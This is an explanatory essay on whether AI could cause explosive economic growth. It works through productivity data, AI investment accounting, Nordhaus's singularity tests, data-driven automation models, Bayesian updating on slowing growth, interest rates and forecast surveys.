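AI companies sell much the same models in Europe as in the United States, so European productivity offers another check. British TFP fell by 1.7 percent in 2023 and by 0.5 percent in 2024, according to *Economic Growth and the AI Revolution*, while American TFP grew by about 1.5 percent in both years. European Central Bank figures show that output per hour rose by about 1 percent in the euro area between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2024, compared with nearly 7 percent in the United States.

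If access to AI were enough to raise productivity, Britain and the euro area should have improved too. American firms may have adopted AI faster, and American output includes that of the companies that make the leading models. But Europe also had a much larger rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and its governments had paid firms to keep staff during the pandemic. The gap with Europe had opened by 2024, which is too early for AI to explain much of it if Luck's industry comparison is right.

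### Spending on AI and gains from using it

AI can raise GDP before anyone gets any use out of it, because building a data centre counts as investment. This effect is separate from any gain in productivity. During construction, a data centre whose chips will sit idle adds as much to GDP as an equally expensive one whose chips will be used.

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to growth vary widely. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4 percent of GDP. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said early in 2026 that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

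The main difference is imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and then subtract whatever came from abroad:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, including $70 million on servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so American GDP rises by $30 million. That $30 million pays for the building, wiring and installation. Furman's figure is for spending before imports are subtracted, and Hatzius's is for the amount left after.

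Furman's category is also wider, including ordinary office computers and all kinds of software. American programmers write most of that software, so subtracting imports would not reduce his figure to zero. If companies had not built data centres, some of the money, electricity and workers would have gone into other projects, so his 92 percent doesn't mean that the economy would have stopped growing without AI.

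Investment also adds to growth only while it is increasing. If companies spend $400 billion on data centres this year and $400 billion next year, the second year's spending contributes nothing to growth, and a fall would subtract from it. The spending boom's contribution to growth could therefore fade even if the technology were a great success. The spending also reflects what investors expect from AI more than what AI has achieved.

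### How AI output grew 24-fold in a year

The AI industry itself seems to have grown much faster than the economy as a whole. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026) estimates that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by 2,271 percent in 2025, or about 24-fold. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, though he wrote the paper in his roles at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics.

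Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of how much power data centres use, which, for a given mix of chips, shows how much computing they do. They convert these projections into hours of use for each type of chip, then multiply those hours by the price of renting the chip. The result is the value of the computing, whether a company rented the chips or owned them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
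| Value of AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |

Spending grew by 142 percent in 2025. Capacity grew faster, by 214 percent, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Korinek and McKelvey get similar results from data on worldwide chip sales, which come from largely separate sources, after adjusting for the difference between American and global figures.

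The jump from 142 percent to more than 2,000 percent comes from the deflator. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Korinek and McKelvey group models by their scores on standard tests and track the lowest price in each group. For a given level of performance, the price per token fell by about 97 percent a year. But models also gave answers about 2.2 times as long each year, which offset part of the saving. A job that cost $1 one year would have cost about 3 cents the next if answers had stayed the same length, but cost about 6 cents with the longer ones. The price of a given amount of AI work therefore fell by 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much.

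Spending on inference, which means running models for users, rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, and 2.4 × 16 gives growth in inference output of about 39-fold. For training new models, Korinek and McKelvey use estimates that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year. With three times the capacity and nearly three times the efficiency, training output rose about ninefold. They assume that computing is split equally between the two activities, so they average the growth rates, 3,754 percent for inference and 788 percent for training, to get the total of 2,271 percent.

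That equal split rests on anecdotal evidence, because companies publish little about how they use their chips. The deflator matters much more than the split. Official statisticians treat a quality-adjusted price fall of 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional even in fast-moving technologies, so a fall of 94 percent is far outside their experience.

It is also based on test scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the connection between scores and economic value is uncertain. Many people use a powerful model for tasks that a weaker one could do just as well or that are hardly worth doing. A Conversable Economist post on the paper makes the similar point that users may value extra speed and power up to some level and then care much less about any more.

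The industry's output would still have grown almost fivefold if users thought a dollar's worth of inference had only doubled in value over the year, instead of rising 16-fold. A large error in the deflator would therefore change the 2,271 percent figure, but not the conclusion that something in the economy is growing explosively.

### Why so little of this reaches GDP

AI computing is still a small part of the economy. In 2025 it came to $219 billion, or about 0.7 percent of a US GDP of roughly $30 trillion. Computers also once improved rapidly, but they added little to growth while they accounted for only a small share of income.

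Most AI output is also an intermediate input, something one business buys to make something else. GDP counts only final goods and services, since otherwise it would count the same work twice. If a law firm charges its clients $1 million and spends $10,000 of that on AI, only the $1 million counts toward GDP.

Correcting the price of an intermediate input does not by itself change total GDP. Suppose statisticians discover that the law firm got 16 times as much AI for its $10,000 as the year before. They would raise their estimate of the AI company's output, but they would also raise their estimate of the inputs the law firm used, and so lower the firm's own contribution by the same amount. The correction would only move growth from legal services to AI. GDP rises only if the firm uses the better AI to serve more clients, cut its prices or give better advice, and better advice counts only if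 the price index for legal services reflects it.

Some AI output counts as final output in GDP, because households pay for chatbots, foreigners buy American AI services, and national accounts already treat research and development as investment. A better deflator for model training could therefore raise measured GDP, as better deflators for computers did.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound on how much growth the statistics could be missing. If every quality improvement passed fully into final goods and services, American GDP would have grown 2 percentage points faster in 2024 and 4 points faster in 2025. That would require the law firm's clients to benefit from a better model as much as its test scores improved, which is hardly plausible. They do not claim that the error is large enough today to matter much for headline GDP growth.

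Even with the full 4 points, growth would have been under 7 percent, far below Tom Davidson's threshold of 30 percent. But the bound doubled in a year, and if it kept doubling every year, it would reach 32 points in 2028. Anyone using GDP as evidence against an approaching explosion therefore has to keep checking how much of AI's improvement reaches final output, because the bound could soon be too loose to rule one out.

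When the price of a technology collapses, buyers often spend a smaller share of their money on it, as they did with computers after 2000. The value of AI computing instead rose from about 0.13 percent of GDP in 2023 to 0.7 percent in 2025, while its quality-adjusted price fell by 94 percent a year. Either firms and households must have increased their use of it faster than its price fell, or AI companies must have built more capacity because they expected this to happen. Half of the computing is assumed to go to training, so much of the increase may reflect expectations.

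Korinek and McKelvey think the link between AI capacity and GDP could change abruptly. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so their effect depended on how much time and attention people had. AI might instead replace people. Its price would then depend less on last year's models and more on the wages of the workers it competes with, and could fall more slowly. Growth in AI capacity would then raise GDP much more directly.

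This is the threshold version of the explosion hypothesis, stated in terms of prices. It also suggests a warning sign that might appear before GDP growth rises. If the price of AI of a given ability starts to hold steady or rise while companies buy far more of it, AI is probably doing work they would otherwise have paid people to do. Korinek and McKelvey see a hint of this in rising computing prices and the rapid spread of programming tools such as Claude Code, though a chip shortage would also raise prices.

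### More code, but few more users

Programming is the best place to look for such a change because AI has advanced furthest there. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent, according to a September 2026 description of their results by the MIT Sloan School of Management. The number of software releases rose by 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

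An increase of 180 percent means 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the additional code may have made the programs better, but some probably replaced code that already worked or went into projects that nobody finished.

Weak links would produce much the same result. Before releasing a program, developers have to decide what it should do, check the code, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose writing code was 36 percent of the work before AI, AI made it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else took as long as before. Each release would then take 64 + 36/2.8 = 77 percent as long, and the same people could produce 1/0.77 = 1.3 times as many. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures show that a very large gain in one task is compatible with a modest gain in finished products, though they don't prove that weak links were the cause.

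The last step, from releases to downloads, depends on people outside the software industry. Someone who already has a good calendar app doesn't need another. Developers can compete for users' attention by releasing more programs, but that doesn't create more attention.

A rough calculation shows how much each step matters for GDP. Software industries produce about 6.3 percent of American business output, according to the Imperial College paper on AI and innovation. If their real output rose by 180 percent, business output would rise by about 11 percent. A 30 percent rise would add about 1.9 percent, or roughly 0.6 points a year over three years. If users got nothing from the extra releases, there would be no gain.

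Downloads are an imperfect measure of value. A bank that writes software for its own staff never offers it for download, and a program with only a hundred users may save each of them many hours. Companies may also use AI to produce the same software with fewer programmers, which would raise productivity without adding releases. That gain would show up in output per hour, but Luck's comparison of industries found no sign of it up to 2024.

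## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching growth explosion

If AI's progress can stay out of GDP for years, other statistics might show an approaching explosion sooner. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, worked out what else should change in an economy that is heading for explosive growth, then looked for those changes in American data. He circulated a draft in 2015, revised it as Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, and published the final version in 2021. By "singularity" he means growth above 20 percent a year, a lower bar than the 30 percent that Davidson (2021) set in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

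Nordhaus starts by pointing out that an economy needs more than information. People need food, and factories need labour, energy and materials. Rapid progress in computing therefore raises overall growth only if information can replace other goods that people buy or other inputs that firms use.

### When people buy more information

Suppose an economy makes information goods and handicrafts. Productivity in information grows by 10 percent a year and productivity in handicrafts doesn't grow, so information gets steadily cheaper. Total growth depends on how people respond to the falling price. If the elasticity of substitution between the two goods, σ, is above one, people buy so much more information that they spend a rising share of their money on it:

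growth of information's share relative to handicrafts' = (σ − 1) × difference in productivity growth

With σ at 1.25, the relative share grows by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percent a year. Computers made up about 2.0 percent of American consumption in 2000, and at this pace they would have reached 2.6 percent a decade later, which is close to what happened. This shift doesn't matter much, because an extra 0.6 percent of spending on goods that improve by 10 percent a year raises consumption growth by only 0.06 percentage points.

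Even if all spending went to information, growth could only approach 10 percent, the rate at which information improves. Nordhaus concludes that changes in what people buy can speed up growth but can't make it explode.

The data show little sign even of the speed-up. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across up to 89 categories of American consumption. From 1929 to 2012, a category whose relative price fell by 10 percent typically lost 4 to 5 percent of its share of spending, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. The relationship reversed between 1990 and 2013, but too weakly to rule out chance. Overall, he estimates that shifts in spending have slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percent a year.

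### When machines replace workers

Production offers a route to unlimited growth, because firms can use machines to make more machines. In Nordhaus's model, capital stands for information technology and labour stands for every other input:

growth of output = α × (growth in the quality of capital + growth in its amount) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Under competition, α is capital's share of income. Suppose machines get 10 percent cheaper relative to workers. If σ, now the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 1.25, firms use about 14 percent more machines per worker. Their spending on machines relative to wages rises by about 3 percent (0.9 × 1.14 ≈ 1.03), so capital's share rises. If σ is 0.8, they use only about 9 percent more machines per worker, and capital's share falls.

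A rising capital share gives more weight to the faster-growing input. If capital, adjusted for quality, grows by 13 percent a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 4.6 percent a year when capital's share, α, is 0.35 and by 10.4 percent when it is 0.8.

Faster output growth then lets people invest in more capital. Once α is close to one, output is proportional to capital multiplied by its quality. If each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and people invest a fifth of output, capital grows by 10 percent a year before wear and tear. If the quality of capital doubles, each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year, and capital grows by 20 percent a year, rising to 40 percent if quality doubles again.

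Nordhaus simulated this economy with σ at 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years and passed 20 percent around when capital's share passed 80 percent. By year 80, wages were growing by 200 percent a year, although workers received a vanishing share of output.

Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the pace of innovation is constant. With σ below one, the same innovation would eventually leave output per person almost stagnant.

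### Six tests

The model implies that productivity growth, capital's share of income and the importance of information technology should all rise before an explosion. Nordhaus tested these predictions. He also tested the elasticity itself and whether official statistics miss the gains.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | American data | Result | Time until growth passes 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
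| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | 1948–2014 | Ambiguous, with main estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 | |
| Rising productivity growth | 1890–2014 | Negative, with a peak in the 1950s | |
| Rising capital share of income | 1948–2015 | Positive, up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 100 years |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | 1960–2012 | Negative, down 0.2 percent a year since 2000 | |
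| Rising share of information capital in all capital | 1960–2012 | Positive, up from 4.6 to 10.1 percent | More than 100 years |
| Unexplained productivity gains outside information technology | 1987–2014 | Negative, with no general acceleration | |

The last test relies on the fact that businesses buy most information technology. If statisticians underestimated how much better an airline's computers had become, the gains would appear in the airline's own TFP. Nordhaus found that TFP in computers and electronics grew by 7.6 percent a year, but he saw no general acceleration in other industries.

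This test doesn't cover products that households buy. Nordhaus puts those at about 2.5 percent of GDP, and calculates that missing 10 percentage points of yearly productivity growth in them would hide 0.025 points of total growth. The correct figure is 2.5 percent of 10 points, or 0.25 points, which is ten times his figure but still only a sixth of the American productivity slowdown after 2004.

Nordhaus estimated the date of the crossing by extending the two positive trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income was rising by 0.47 points a year across the whole economy, which would take it to 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He calls such projections primitive. They were also out of date by the time he published them. A capital-stock spreadsheet in the files that Nordhaus (2021) deposited as *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* was last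 saved in June 2014.

### Labour's share at a record low

In the newest reading of the income test, labour's share of output in American nonfarm businesses fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, as ANI reported from official figures. Labour's share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what workers produce per hour. Over the preceding year, hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after adjusting for consumer price inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent.

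If labour receives 53 percent, capital receives the other 47. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80 percent, in about 2096. Labour's record low therefore leaves his date almost unchanged. To reach 80 percent by 2040, capital's share would have to rise by about 2.4 points a year, five times as fast.

Automation can lower labour's share, but so can weaker competition, which lets firms charge higher prices without paying their workers more. Companies that move their most labour-intensive work abroad also pay out less of their remaining income in wages. Some capital income only replaces worn-out equipment, and this part grows when firms switch from buildings to software and servers, which don't last as long. Nordhaus adds that mismeasurement and housing may explain much of the earlier rise in capital's share, although housing matters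 mainly for the whole-economy figures.

Labour's share also began falling long before modern AI. Nordhaus cites the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that it fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012. If AI were now causing most of the decline, labour's share should be falling faster than before, and falling most in the industries that use AI most.

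### Investment in information technology

A shift towards computing should appear in investment before it appears in the capital stock, because the stock includes what firms bought in previous decades. Business investment is usually 13 or 14 percent of American GDP. Furman put investment in information-processing equipment and software at about 4 percent of GDP in early 2025, so roughly 30 percent of business investment went to information technology.

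Technology's share of investment can rise without machines replacing workers. Companies may be building data centres for customers they won't get. Weak demand for offices also raises the share, even if spending on technology stays the same, because it reduces investment in buildings.

Nordhaus's test is very demanding because it uses the capital stock. If a company spends equal amounts each year on servers that last four years and buildings that last forty, servers will end up as only 9 percent of its capital. For servers to reach 80 percent, they would have to receive about 98 percent of its investment. Nordhaus took the 80 percent threshold from capital's share of income in his simulation, and there is no clear reason to apply it to the makeup of the capital stock.

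A participant in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* also doubts that information capital would crowd out other capital while physical capital kept growing slowly. An economy full of robots would need factories and power stations as well as chips. The participant still counts the tests as evidence against a growth explosion soon.

### Twelve indicators at Stanford

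The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's tests every month. It keeps his measures of productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital, and adds several new indicators. It finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

| Evidence for an explosion | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
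| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity, TFP and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

A "strong" rating means less than it seems to. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent value higher than 95 percent of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. An indicator that was already rising in 2010 can earn a strong rating just by continuing to rise. Both strong indicators were already rising then, and the lab describes each as continuing its historical upward trend.

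Some indicators would also be rated mild or strong by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, we would expect about one in five, or 2.4 of the twelve, to get these ratings, compared with the five that did.

The mild ratings could also have other causes. The lab values equipment at current prices, so a chip shortage could raise the share of information equipment even if firms own no more of it. Electric cars and new factories add to electricity demand, as data centres do. Work on new drugs counts as research, so it can raise the combined share of software and research without any contribution from AI.

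Labour productivity growth is rated neutral, even though the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, thinks AI has already raised it. Both judgements can be right, because a modest increase can stay within the normal range.

The lab leaves out Nordhaus's ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. Firms might build up a lot of capital before automation raised output much, but once machines did most of the work, each unit of capital would produce more and more. The direction is also ambiguous in Nordhaus's equations. As α approaches one, output becomes proportional to quality-adjusted capital, so the ratio of quality-adjusted capital to output levels off, while the unadjusted ratio falls. American capital and output grew at almost the same rate in 2025, so the ratio would provide little evidence even if its expected direction were clear.

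### How much warning?

The opening of the 2021 version, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, claims that the tests "can give early warning signs" of a singularity. Within Nordhaus's model this is true. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, its income relative to labour's has to rise sixfold, from two thirds of labour's income to four times as much. The model links this to the amount of capital:

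capital's income ÷ labour's income is proportional to (quality-adjusted capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so quality-adjusted capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. That takes about 67 years if the quality of capital improves by 10 percent a year and its quantity grows by 4 percent. Capital's share would visibly rise during those decades.

With σ at 1.05, the same rise takes about 280 years, and with σ below one it never happens. The timing depends almost entirely on this elasticity, which is also the hardest quantity to estimate from Nordhaus's data. His estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 without a trend that lets technology favour capital or labour over time, and 0.66 with one. The estimates in the more recent studies that Jones and Tonetti cite are well below one.

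Nordhaus's signs suit the gradual version of the explosion hypothesis, but they could miss the threshold version entirely. In the earlier weak-links example, where machines work for free, growth reached 10 percent in the 90th year and passed 30 percent in the 97th. Because the machines earn no income, labour would still receive everything the economy produced in the 97th year. The example is extreme, since real machines cost money, but it shows that capital's share of income can stay low until very late. GDP growth gives a better warning in this example, because it reaches 10 percent about seven years before it passes 30 percent.

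Nordhaus himself describes the importance of replacing the last worker. If an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, output per pilot doubles, and if it needs none, output per pilot becomes infinite. However, his tests check for steady trends and would not show how close an industry is to needing no workers.

### Automation that feeds on data

Later models allow an explosion without the high elasticity that Nordhaus requires. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), every task produces data that make machines better at it. Recordings from a call centre, for instance, can train a system to answer the calls. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers, so the data workers produce help machines replace them.

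If the amount of capital is fixed, the last tasks are automated slowly. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. For example, if it halved between year 10 and year 20, it might halve again in year 40 and once more in year 80. People keep these tasks because using machines for them is still too expensive.

The result changes when firms can reinvest output in more capital. Data then improve existing machines and let them do new tasks, while investment supplies more machines for both old and new tasks. Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth explodes within a finite time, even if tasks are poor substitutes for each other and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. Capital and labour don't have to be good substitutes across the economy at any point before the explosion, so an elasticity of substitution below one would be no reassurance in such an economy.

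Wages would be a poor guide as well. The forum summary of Nordhaus's paper lists accelerating wages as a sign of a singularity and treats their slow growth as evidence against one. American private-business wages grew by only 1.5 percent a year after inflation from 2000 to 2013, down from 2.6 percent in the 1990s. But in the data model, wages rise at first and then stagnate, even as output explodes. Labour's share of income must eventually collapse in both models, so a falling share is a more reliable sign than accelerating wages, though it may come late.

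The proof gives no date, and it relies on the strong assumptions that data never lose their value and that production needs only capital and labour, with no fixed supply of land, energy or minerals to limit it. The second assumption excludes Vinding's physical bottlenecks.

The model does give a reason to look at individual industries. When data from some tasks help with others, a core of data-rich industries can automate almost completely while people still do most of the work elsewhere. National averages could hide this for a long time. One of Stanford's supply-chain measures is designed to find something similar by adding up capital income at every stage of production. Suppose an electronics firm sells a $100 device, pays $60 for parts and $25 in wages, and keeps $15 as capital income. If its suppliers pay half of their $60 in wages and keep the other half as capital income, capital receives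 $15 + $30 = $45 of the $100. A figure of $100 would mean that machines were making machines with no paid human work at any stage.

For American electronics, this share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. But much of the world's chip manufacturing is in Asia, so American figures may not be the best place to look for a rise.

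## How far slow growth should move a forecast

Falling growth rates are evidence against an imminent growth explosion only if they are more likely when no explosion is coming than when one is. Vinding thinks they are, but calls the evidence weak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, can be used to calculate how much this evidence should change a forecast, although the probabilities entered into it are still judgements.

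### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9. After an observation, the odds change like this:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of slowing growth if an explosion is coming, divided by its probability if none is coming. If slowing growth is half as probable when an explosion is coming, the ratio is 0.5. That halves the odds of an explosion, so a forecast of 10 percent, or odds of 1:9, falls to odds of 1:18, or about 5 percent. If slowing growth is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 10 percent, however much growth has slowed.

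The gradual and threshold versions of the hypothesis make different predictions about the past sixty years, so they need separate rows. The following purely illustrative example starts with a 10 percent chance of an explosion, split equally between the two versions.

| Hypothesis | Chance before | Probability of slowing growth | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual version | 5% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
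| Threshold version | 5% | 0.6 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| No explosion | 90% | 0.6 | 54.0% | 93.9% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 57.5 percent. Slowing growth has the same probability in the second and third rows because the threshold version changes nothing about growth until machines can do nearly everything. Until then, growth depends on ageing, schooling, trade and ordinary invention, as it would with no explosion ahead.

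The chance of an explosion falls from 10 percent to about 6, and the gradual version's share of that chance falls from half to a seventh. So someone who accepts these inputs should think an explosion less likely, but should expect less warning if one comes.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of an explosion after |
|---|---|
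| None | 6.1% |
| The whole 10 percent starts on the gradual version | 1.8% |
| The whole 10 percent starts on the threshold version | 10.0% |
| Slowing growth has probability 0 on the gradual version | 5.3% |
| Slowing growth has probability 0.3 on the gradual version | 7.7% |
| Slowing growth has probability 0.9 on the other two hypotheses | 5.8% |
| Slowing growth has probability 0.5 on the threshold version only | 5.3% |

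The initial split between the two versions matters most, since it can leave the forecast anywhere from 1.8 to 10 percent. Even if slow growth refuted the gradual version completely, a forecaster who began with an equal split would still be at 5.3 percent. The starting figure of 10 percent also has a large effect on the final number, but it doesn't determine how strong the evidence is.

How much slow growth should change a forecast therefore depends on why the forecaster expects an explosion. Someone who extrapolates from the long acceleration of history, as Roodman's model does, has put most of the probability on a gradual version of the explosion and should revise a lot. A forecast based on machines that can fully replace researchers and factory workers should change little.

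The value of 0.1 may also be too low for the gradual version, since it would be fair only if that version predicted a large rise in growth by now. Slower population growth alone took 0.8 percentage points off world growth between the 1960s and the 2010s, enough to hide a modest contribution from machines. With 0.3 instead of 0.1, the forecast falls only to 7.7 percent.

Vinding could object to the threshold row. If growth slowed because energy, hardware and physical limits were holding the economy back, those bottlenecks would remain after machines had learned every human task. A slowdown would then be somewhat more probable in a world where no explosion is possible, so it would count slightly against the threshold version too. The last row of the table allows for this. The effect is small because much of the slowdown comes from causes unrelated to physical bottlenecks, such as smaller families.

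### Counting the same slowdown twice

Vinding's declining trends overlap. This matters because, under Bayes' rule, weak evidence adds up only if each new trend provides information that the earlier ones didn't.

A forecaster who gives an explosion a 10 percent chance might then see three growth series fall, each fall being half as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. If the falls are independent, together they are an eighth as likely, so the odds of an explosion drop from 1:9 to 1:72 and its probability drops to about 1.4 percent. If all three series fell for one shared reason, the second and third add no evidence after the first, and the probability drops only to about 5 percent.

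Most real cases are somewhere in between. The correct method is to ask, for each further series, how probable its decline was *given the declines already counted*. Suppose the first series has a ratio of 0.5, the second has 0.8 given the first, and the third has 0.9 given both. The combined ratio is 0.36, which lowers a probability of 10 percent to 3.8 percent.

Vinding's list includes the growth of world output, world energy use, the speed of the fastest supercomputers, the clock speed of processors, computations per unit of energy, the price of hard-drive storage, and economists' forecasts. If all seven were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of one half, together they would cut a 10 percent probability to less than 0.1 percent. Vinding doesn't claim a reduction that large.

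The seven trends amount to perhaps two or three independent pieces of evidence. Supercomputers, clock speeds and computations per unit of energy all depend on smaller and more efficient transistors, so one difficulty in chip-making slows all three. Hard drives store data magnetically, so their trend is somewhat more independent. Vinding points out that energy use closely follows world output. This supports his argument that an explosion would need far more energy, but it also means that the slowdown in energy use is mostly the slowdown in output measured again. Economists look at past growth when they make forecasts, so their pessimism also partly reflects the slowdown in output.

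That leaves the slowdowns in output and hardware, and perhaps some evidence from storage and physical limits. Even the first two aren't fully independent. The hardware evidence also has to include the rapid growth in the total supply of AI computing.

### Output as a warning sign

In his 2021 report, Tom Davidson sees the recent slowdown as a reason to doubt simple extrapolation. He attributes it largely to the demographic transition, which weakened the feedback loop in which higher output led to a larger population. If AI could restore that loop, the slowdown was about equally likely whether or not an AI growth explosion is coming, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

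Davidson also gave at least a 25 percent chance, and tentatively about 40 percent, that growth would slow by 2100 to about 1.4 percent a year, a rate at which the world economy doubles about every 50 years. He could consider this more likely than an explosion and still put the chance of an explosion above 10 percent, because a slowdown raises the probability of fading growth mostly by lowering the probability that growth stays near 3 percent.

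In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects world output to complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. He reasons that before anyone builds an AI system capable of transforming the economy, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already very useful.

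Christiano's prediction makes output a good warning sign for the last stage of an explosion, but not for the decades before it. World growth of 3 percent is strong evidence that output won't double within the next year. It is only weak evidence about the 2040s, because the prediction doesn't require growth to have risen by now.

The earlier weak-links example, in which machines take over 1 percent of all tasks each year, shows how late the warning could come. Output doubles between years 92 and 96, as the share of tasks left to people falls from 8 to 4 percent, and doubles again in a single year, between years 98 and 99. This fits Christiano's prediction, yet growth stays at or below about 2 percent a year for the first half of the century.

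Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued against relying on GDP at all in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He was interested in the point at which it becomes too late to prevent an AI catastrophe. AI systems might reach that point by becoming good at research, hacking or persuasion before they had done much for the world economy, so ordinary growth would not show that the point was still far off.

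His argument is more about when the danger will come than how large the eventual boom will be. It is no reason to expect explosive growth, and someone who accepts it could expect AI to become very powerful while growth stays ordinary. But it does weaken the common inference that slow growth means powerful AI must still be far away.

### What interest rates can rule out

GDP describes the past, but the price of a long-term bond depends on what investors expect. In work first published in 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting expected inflation, should rise if investors expect an explosion. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. In the simplest version:

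real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, impatience is 1 percent a year and growth is certain, then 2 percent growth gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and 30 percent growth gives 31 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add that an expected catastrophe would also raise rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

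The argument works well against investors being *confident* of an explosion and much less well against their giving it a small chance. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year for 20 years and then either continues at 2 percent or jumps to 30 percent for a decade. With γ at 1, a 30-year bond's yield responds as follows:

| Chance of an explosion, in investors' view | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
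|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.3 points |
| 50 percent | 2.0 points |
| 100 percent | 8.1 points |

If the explosion happens, people consume about 11 times as much in year 30 as they otherwise would, so a dollar from the bond is worth about an eleventh as much to them. A 10 percent chance of this lowers the bond's price by about 9 percent, which raises its annual yield over 30 years by only about 0.3 percentage points. Government borrowing or a change in inflation risk could easily move rates by more. Interest rates are therefore weak evidence of whether investors give an explosion a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance.

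Low interest rates are evidence about investors' beliefs, which are evidence about the economy only if investors have thought carefully about whether AI could cause a growth explosion. Those beliefs also depend partly on the same growth record, so a forecaster who has already accounted for the slowdown should give low interest rates less weight.

### What economists and AI researchers forecast

The most detailed recent forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast American growth first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, and then assuming a given pace up to 2030.

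In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can go anywhere human drivers can. In the rapid one, it does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and just as cheaply and reliably. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

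The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth, as averages over the five years before 2030 and 2050.

| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

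No group's median growth forecast is close to 30 percent, even in the rapid scenario. In that scenario, the typical economist gave a 10 percent chance to growth above 7 percent for 2050. Karger and colleagues calculate that growth of 3.5 percent rather than 2.5 percent would still make the American economy 25 percent larger by 2050.

GDP growth also understates the productivity gains economists expect in the rapid scenario. They forecast labour productivity growth of 4.0 percent a year by 2050, but expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 55 percent, from about 62 percent now.

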